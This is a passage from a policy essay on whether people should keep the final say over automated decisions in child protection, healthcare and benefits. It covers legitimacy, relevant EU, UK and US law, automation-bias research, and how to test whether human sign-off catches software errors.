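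Delegation also doesn't necessarily remove agent-regret entirely. The official who chose the system could feel it because, like the driver, she helped bring about the result. Her regret would be more distant than a judge's, because she never met Danny or heard Tess. Susienka worries that this distance weakens people's sense of responsibility.

### Power in the public's name

A judge who removes Danny or takes control of Walter's money is using the power of the state, while a doctor who recommends hospice for Joan is not. Even when the judge's decision is correct, the state needs some right to enforce it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that government agencies must be accurate, but must also act lawfully, give reasons, allow participation and submit to review. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies everyone's benefits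 correctly but leaves the people affected with no meaningful way to challenge the rule.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further, describing a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions that are legitimate only if a person takes part in making them. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterward isn't enough. On this view, authority must be traceable to a human decision-maker, and it isn't if the chain of authority ends in an algorithm.

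One reply is that the chain would end in a legislature. Elected representatives already authorize rules that officials apply without much thought, and they could authorize an AI system in the same way. A legislature can cut everyone's benefits without hearing from each person affected. Huq notes, however, that some legal scholars distinguish such general rules from decisions that depend on facts about particular people, for which they think due process requires an oral hearing. Danny's removal is a decision of the second kind.

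Voters can't read a neural network the way they can read a rule before their representatives pass it, but this difference is smaller than it looks, because a legislature that tells judges to act on "imminent danger" doesn't know how they will apply it. A county may also find it easier to cancel a software contract than to remove a bad judge. If the county publishes the system's error rates, lets outsiders test it and can switch it off, the public may have more control over the system than over its judges. The argument from legitimacy is therefore a strong one for public control and a hearing, but a weaker one for having a person make every decision.

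In November 2026, AI company leaders argued over whether people should hand authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human control.

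Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

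Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to child removal, which is life-critical, could be a single task for software, and is also an act of government.

### Losing the habit of deciding

The remaining argument concerns everyone else in the county. If software decided every child removal for 20 years, few people would know how to judge whether it was deciding well. *When AI Does the Work* warns that an institution can keep producing safe results while losing the habits that allow people to hold it accountable.

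Judges who decide individual cases also learn what is wrong with the law. A judge who removes six children in a month because their parents have lost their apartments may start asking why the county will pay for foster care but not for rent. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's view that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A system that applied the law perfectly might never lead anyone to ask that question. Susienka also draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies break down when people lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society because they feel that their contribution doesn't matter.

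These are predictions, and none of these authors measures how much skill a community loses. The skill may also be worth less than they assume, since Allegheny's screeners worked for years without learning what happened to the families they judged. A county could preserve some skill by having judges decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. It could also publish patterns in the system's decisions, which might reveal the housing problem sooner than one judge would.

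The moral objection is more serious. If a less accurate judge leaves a child with a parent who injures him, the child has been harmed for the sake of his neighbors' civic education. They could learn in ways that don't harm him, such as by studying old cases. Huq makes a similar point about rights in general. He thinks that if the problem is how a society distributes power, it is better to address that directly than to rely on individuals to demand a human decision one at a time.

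### A right to a better machine

*The right to human decision* reports that governments governing most of the world's population have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that there is no general right of this kind. He considers accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning and the effects on society, and finds that none of them justifies such a right. Susienka mistakenly lists him among its advocates.

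Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show why people need human review, but Huq replies that we should compare all the errors a system makes with and without review. A reviewer who helps Taylor may also reverse correct decisions about other applicants. People with more money or education may be more likely to appeal, whether or not their cases are stronger. If the software confuses people's records, fixing it would help everyone it might misidentify, including those who never appeal.

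Huq supports this with evidence from criminal justice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Other studies found that when probation officers overrode predictions of reoffending, they made them less accurate.

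The sentencing evidence shows that judges became less consistent, which isn't quite the same as making more errors. The probation studies are more direct evidence, but they may not apply to child protection. In Colorado, workers who saw the risk score did at least as well as the score would have done alone, by researchers' estimate. Whether human review adds or removes errors has to be tested for each kind of decision.

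Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that the system does not rely on flawed training data, meets common standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality. For Tess, such a right could mean seeing the records the system used, correcting them, and learning how often it is wrong about families like hers. That would be a real improvement on a score the county keeps from her. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq's argument and says he thinks people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right.

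Huq's argument has two limits. In a footnote, he admits that he has no complete theory of what makes a state legitimate, so he can't fully answer someone who thinks legitimacy requires personal participation. He also says that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, at least until they can settle moral questions. Removing Danny is plainly such a decision. In 2020 Huq saw no reason to expect machines to make these decisions in the foreseeable future. Language models have since become much better at moral reasoning, which weakens the second limit, but Huq was not defending the use of machines to decide a case like Danny's.

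### How much accuracy is the claim worth?

Under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018. The city went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq mentions the case as an example of public unease about machines. Some residents presumably trusted human judgment more, while others went on living with bad pipes that the tool would have found.

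Suppose having a person decide raises the chance of a wrong decision by *g*. Let *H* be the harm of a wrong decision and *V* the value to the family of having a person decide. If we simply add up benefits and harms, having a person decide is worthwhile when *V* is greater than *g* × *H*. This means *V* must be more than a fiftieth of *H* if the chance of a wrong decision rises by 2 percentage points, and more than a fifth if it rises by 20.

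A parent might accept the first trade-off, but probably not the second. Most people in the survey about the boy's surgery chose the computer once its success rate was 20 points higher than the doctor's. But they were imagining an operation, and might have answered differently about a court.

Someone who believes in rights may refuse to weigh a human judge against extra mistakes. We don't abolish a defendant's right to a trial because a faster method would make slightly fewer mistakes, and courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt knowingly let some guilty people go. But that right mainly protects the defendant from a wrongful conviction. If Tess has a right to a human judge, Danny suffers much of the harm from the judge's extra mistakes and gets little of the benefit. This is the best reason to accept fewer extra mistakes for the sake of a human judge in child protection than a patient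 might accept in her own case.

Tess's claim doesn't require the judge to ignore good evidence, so *g* should be the gap between the system alone and a judge who has seen its output. If removals turn out like Colorado's screening decisions, having a person decide has no measurable downside, and even a modest claim to a human decision should prevail. The choice is difficult only if a good trial shows that more children are harmed when a person is involved.

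### Can a person give up the claim?

If the claim exists to protect the person affected, they should usually be able to give it up. Susienka accepts this, and says that people who have faced biased treatment might prefer an AI judge and that others shouldn't necessarily stop them from having one. A Black mother who expects caseworkers to treat her unfairly could have a good reason to make that choice.

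Ten years ago Joan could have signed a form letting a preference predictor choose her treatment if she lost capacity. She might have wanted to spare her daughters the decision, and patients can already give that authority to a friend. But the timing of her consent would matter. In the interview on Harvard Medical School's website, Brendel said that people who have lived with a disease such as ALS for a long time often know when they have reached their limit, whereas cancer patients with depression often change their minds about wanting to die after treatment for their symptoms. Joan should therefore be able to withdraw her consent while she has capacity. The hospital might also have replaced the predictor since she signed, so the form should name a person to decide in that case.

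Walter could likewise have agreed years ago to let his bank's software block his card. But the caseworker now doubts his capacity, and would have the same reason to doubt whether he can agree to let software assess it.

Tess can give up her own claim to a human judge, but only if she has a fair choice. If the county offered her a decision by software tomorrow or a hearing in six weeks, with Danny in foster care until then, she might choose the software just to get him back sooner. Her consent also can't settle what Danny is owed.

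Danny is too young to consent. A lawyer appointed for him would have to consider his interests, and at four he has much more to gain from a correct decision than from one made by a person. At 18, he may want someone to explain why the court took him from his mother. The court can prepare for that by keeping a full record of the reasons and making sure an official can explain them, so his future need for an explanation is a weak reason to give him a less accurate decision now.

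## Does requiring a human to sign off keep a person responsible?

Lawmakers who want people to stay in charge usually require someone to approve what the software recommends. An agency can then use AI and still name a person who made the decision. But a supervisor can approve a recommendation without reading the case file, and if the decision turns out badly, she may take the blame for a mistake she had little chance of catching.

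### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The main rule in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are explicit consent, some contracts, and decisions that a law authorizes with safeguards.

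An agency might try to avoid the rule by having an official click "approve" each time. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) warns of this loophole, but also cites guidance from the UK's data regulator that a "rubberstamped" decision still counts as automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A court could reason the same way about a risk score that a child protection agency nearly always followed, even if an official approved each decision.

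The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July postponed them to December 2, 2027.

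Even then, they may not cover a child protection hotline, because the list doesn't mention child protection. It does include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and systems that help judges research facts and apply the law. A model that helped a judge weigh the evidence about Danny would fit the second description. A model that hotline staff used to decide which families to visit doesn't clearly fit either, since an investigation isn't a benefit that Tess applied for.

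The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can leave many significant decisions to software if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, as decisions about hospice and abuse often would. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no person had "meaningful" involvement, so a signature alone doesn't exempt a decision from these rules either.

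The United States has no general rule of this kind, but it has rules for particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional has to decide. Private Medicare plans must consider each patient's circumstances, and a suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In 2024 CMS told these plans that they could use software to predict how long a patient would need care after a hospital stay, but couldn't end coverage based on that prediction alone. UnitedHealth's nH Predict makes such predictions. These rules apply to insurers, so they wouldn't stop a hospital from letting a model recommend hospice for Joan.

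Child removal has the most demanding sign-off, because a judge must order it if the parents object. To claim federal foster care money, a state also needs a judge to find that staying at home would be contrary to this particular child's welfare. The judge can question the caseworker and hear from Tess. But these rules don't limit who can write the agency report that the judge reads first, or prevent an AI from writing it.

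### When people correct the software

A technical fault in Allegheny County let researchers test whether screeners notice when a score is wrong. During its first 17 months, the tool sometimes showed screeners the wrong score, often because a database query had returned zero for something that was on record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the screeners did.

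Screeners sent investigators 66 percent of the reports flagged for a default investigation, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when the software had understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others.

The screeners weren't approving everything, but they still sent investigators to more than half of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because "mistake" here means only that the displayed score differed from the model's corrected score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records, which showed the missing history, and had learned to do the job without a score. New staff would lack that training. However, *Heterogeneity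 in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors, so access to the records may have mattered more.

Allegheny's staff also reduced a racial gap that the score alone would have produced. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a rule of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. After the county sent the researchers better data, they published new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

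| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff who saw the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The rule would have led to many more investigations than staff ordered, which could explain part of the difference. But in the original analysis, staff had the smaller gap at every cutoff the researchers tried.

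A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. The original data suggested that the score alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who saw it. With the corrected data, staff were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now say they can't tell which was better.

In interviews with Cheng and colleagues, six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, and too low if they had little history. They adjusted for this in individual cases. One caseworker recommended investigating a mother whose score was only 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems. The caseworker said she would not have recommended investigating if only one or two of these had been present.

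In Grimon and Mills's trial, the software seemed instead to correct people's judgments about low-scoring Black children. People and software may therefore be able to correct each other, but only if people sometimes change their minds when the software's score conflicts with their judgment.

### When people explain the score away

In some settings, they rarely do. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The meetings were part of a different trial from Grimon and Mills's. Only some teams could see a risk score, and they were supposed to look at it after their first discussion.

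Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score supported their decision, they moved on to the next report, and nobody questioned it. When it didn't, they usually looked for reasons why the software was wrong. Some reasons were good, such as the software's inability to read the new allegation. In other cases, workers thought a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model didn't use criminal records.

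Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at cuts that nobody had ruled out as abuse. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a worker to contact the colleagues who were already investigating the family. Overall, the scores were not significantly linked to the teams' decisions. The recordings date from soon after the county introduced the tool, so workers may since have changed how they use it.

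These workers were plainly making their own decisions, but the county got little from the software. As Haim and Vaithianathan describe the dilemma, a tool may have almost no effect if workers are free to ignore it, but if the agency pushes them to follow it, the decision is less clearly theirs.

### When people follow the machine

In other kinds of work, people often follow machines too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or act on its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored the instruments in a flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid.

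Experts also sometimes follow AI suggestions that are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms next to a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

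Those radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so seeing the evidence clearly isn't always enough. Allegheny's staff did better, possibly because of the order in which they worked. According to Cheng and colleagues, a caseworker there made her own recommendation before she ran the tool, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better if they had to make a preliminary decision first. The two jobs differ in many other ways, but a county could test this explanation by varying when screeners see the score.

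Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies promise. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. American judges often override risk scores, typically to keep more defendants in jail, and their overrides are often harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

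Green's conclusion is too strong for child protection, since workers in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have done no worse than the score alone. But he also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt tools that aren't good enough.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence. If it can, it has to be reliable enough for that purpose, and letting the judge disagree with it doesn't make it more reliable.

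New York City's child protection agency also defends its algorithms by appealing to human judgment. According to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a highly critical article, the agency has gone from one algorithm in 2018 to six. The agency says the public doesn't need to oversee them because they only decide which cases staff should review first, and staff make the final decisions. But if staff never reach the cases at the bottom of the list, nobody has decided that those children are safe, even though a person made every final decision.

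Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. This seems right for a tool that affects which children are taken from their parents, so a county that relies on supervisors to catch the tool's errors should have to show that they do.

### Who takes the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when something goes wrong, a person who works with an automated system can take the blame despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

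Green describes a case in Detroit that fits this pattern. Police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had also said that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline.

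The officers deserved some of the blame, since they could have checked the match before arresting anyone. But the chief chose to use software that he knew was usually wrong, and disciplining two officers did not address that choice. A careless person can still be a crumple zone if blaming her protects people who had more control.

A supervisor in Danny's county could end up in the same position. The county buys a system that recommends closing reports, gives her too many to read, and requires her to sign each one. If Danny is hurt, it will look as though she decided not to send anyone, because she signed the report and the person who set her workload didn't.

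### Signing what a machine wrote

An agency can unintentionally delegate much of a decision to AI, even without using a score. In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT while writing a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offenses. The father had reportedly used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but the report described the doll as one of the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development.

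The worker filed the report with the court. About a week later, a legal officer preparing for another hearing noticed problems with it. OVIC, the state's information regulator, reports in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) that the mistakes did not affect what happened to the child. It also reports that the department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 percent, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023.

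OVIC blamed the department as well as the worker. It found that the department had seriously breached privacy rules by giving staff no training or rules on these tools and doing nothing to restrict them. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 5, 2026.

Today's models are far better than those from 2023 and would be less likely to mistake evidence of abuse for good parenting. But the legal officer caught the mistake because the language and analysis looked wrong. When a better model makes a mistake, the rest of the report will probably be well written and well argued, so a reader will have less reason to be suspicious.

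British social workers increasingly use tools such as Magic Notes, which many councils have bought. It records a visit and drafts the notes or an assessment for the social worker to correct. These tools can save hours of typing and let a social worker look at the family instead of a screen, but their drafts can also include things people never said. In 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, reported that one social worker had received a summary that mentioned suicidal thoughts the client had never expressed. The social worker could catch that error because she had been in the room. A manager who approves the assessment the next day, or a judge who reads it months later, didn't hear what the client said.

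Sometimes nobody who uses the summary has seen the events it describes. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a tool that gives the service's caseworkers a summary of the evidence when they first open a case, with a citation to the source document for each point. The service says caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

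The service also lists the risk that caseworkers will rely too much on the summaries. Its remedies include training, guidance, quality checks and a requirement to read the source material. The service tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real cases, but has not published how often the summaries are right. Illingworth is most worried about what the summaries leave out. Caseworkers can use citations to check the claims in a summary, but not to find pages that the software missed.

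Wrongly closing a case is harder to discover than wrongly barring someone. Anyone the service plans to bar gets a letter with the evidence and has eight weeks to respond. If a summary omits a serious allegation and the caseworker closes the case, the accused person has no reason to complain, and the children he works with won't know there was a case.

A software-generated summary can leave the person who signs less independent than a risk score would, even though it seems less intrusive because it is supposed to inform a decision without recommending one. Allegheny's screeners could catch a bad score because they had the records behind it in front of them. A caseworker who reads only the summary sees only the information the software included, and has nothing else to check it against.

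### What would make the signature count?

How often a person disagrees with a system is a poor measure of how well she checks it, though regulators sometimes treat frequent agreement as a sign that people aren't really deciding. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and three supervisors review them.

| Supervisor | Recommendations overridden | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions at the end |
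|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrides at random | 20 | 2 | 18 | 26 |
| Reads the files | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The supervisor who overrides at random looks the most independent, but families would be better off without her. An agency can find out which kind of supervisor it has by adding old cases that contain planted errors to her work. It could remove an earlier report from a summary or attach another child's score. It should then compare how often she rejects the faulty outputs and the sound ones. Allegheny's technical fault amounted to such a test, and screeners rejected mistaken flags only somewhat more often than flags in general. Planted errors work even when the right decision is disputed, because people who disagree about whether to remove Danny can still agree that his file is missing a page.

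If supervisors miss most of the planted errors, the agency needs to find out why. They may not have enough time. In Douglas County, a team spent about 12 minutes on each report. At that rate, a supervisor who has to approve 40 recommendations a day would need a full eight-hour day. The barring service's 16 or so caseworkers share about 1,200 cases a month, which leaves each roughly two hours per case. That seems enough to read most files, but caseworkers might run short of time if managers decide that the summaries save time and double everyone's caseload.

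A supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the system. Danny's supervisor should read the preschool's own account and write down what she would do before she sees the score or a draft assessment. But people who have committed to a view tend to defend it, as the Douglas County teams often did. The agency could also ask her to record her final decision and explain in a sentence why the score did or didn't change her mind. If her two answers never differ, the score probably isn't affecting her decisions, and if she changes her answer to match the score every time, she is probably letting it decide for her.

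The person who signs off also has to be free to refuse without being punished. Allegheny's default for high scores makes it easier to follow the software than to refuse. One team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score. UnitedHealth's employees allegedly risked their jobs by departing from nH Predict. An agency can check its own record by comparing, in cases that went badly, what happened to staff who followed the system with what happened to staff who overruled it. If only those who overruled it got into trouble, other staff will have noticed that following it is safer.

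Recorded reasons let other people see how the supervisor decided. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume that a high-scoring report needs an investigation unless the screening team explains why it doesn't. Workers would then take the score more seriously, but they would also find it easier to agree with the score than to disagree. Asking for a short reason either way, based on something specific to the family, would be fairer. Written reasons are also weaker evidence than they used to be, because a language model can produce a convincing one for any decision. A week later, a manager could ask the supervisor to explain a few of her decisions in person. If she can only repeat what the software wrote, she probably didn't make those decisions herself.

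Finally, Tess needs someone to appeal to who hasn't seen the score. A second official who starts with the same 19 on the screen may repeat the first official's mistake. He should read the file and reach a view before he looks at the score, which he can then use like any other evidence. In court, the agency should tell Tess's lawyer which parts of its report came from software so she can ask the caseworker about them. Appeals won't catch every kind of error, because nobody will appeal for Danny if the agency wrongly leaves him at home. To catch those errors, the agency would need someone to review a sample of closed cases, again reading each file before looking at the score.

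If the supervisor had no time, no evidence of her own or no freedom to refuse, she couldn't realistically have decided otherwise, and it would be unfair to blame her for the result. The director who arranged her work that way should answer for it instead. If she had the time, the evidence and the freedom to refuse but signed without reading, she deserves blame even though the software made the original error.

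Some agencies won't be able to afford to meet these conditions for every report. They could drop the signature and say openly that software makes some of the decisions, with a named official responsible for the system. In Europe, though, that admission would bring the more serious decisions under Article 22, so an agency has a legal reason to keep the signature even when no real review lies behind it. Regulators could remove much of that incentive by asking how many planted errors the agency's reviewers caught, and treating the decisions as automated if they caught almost none.
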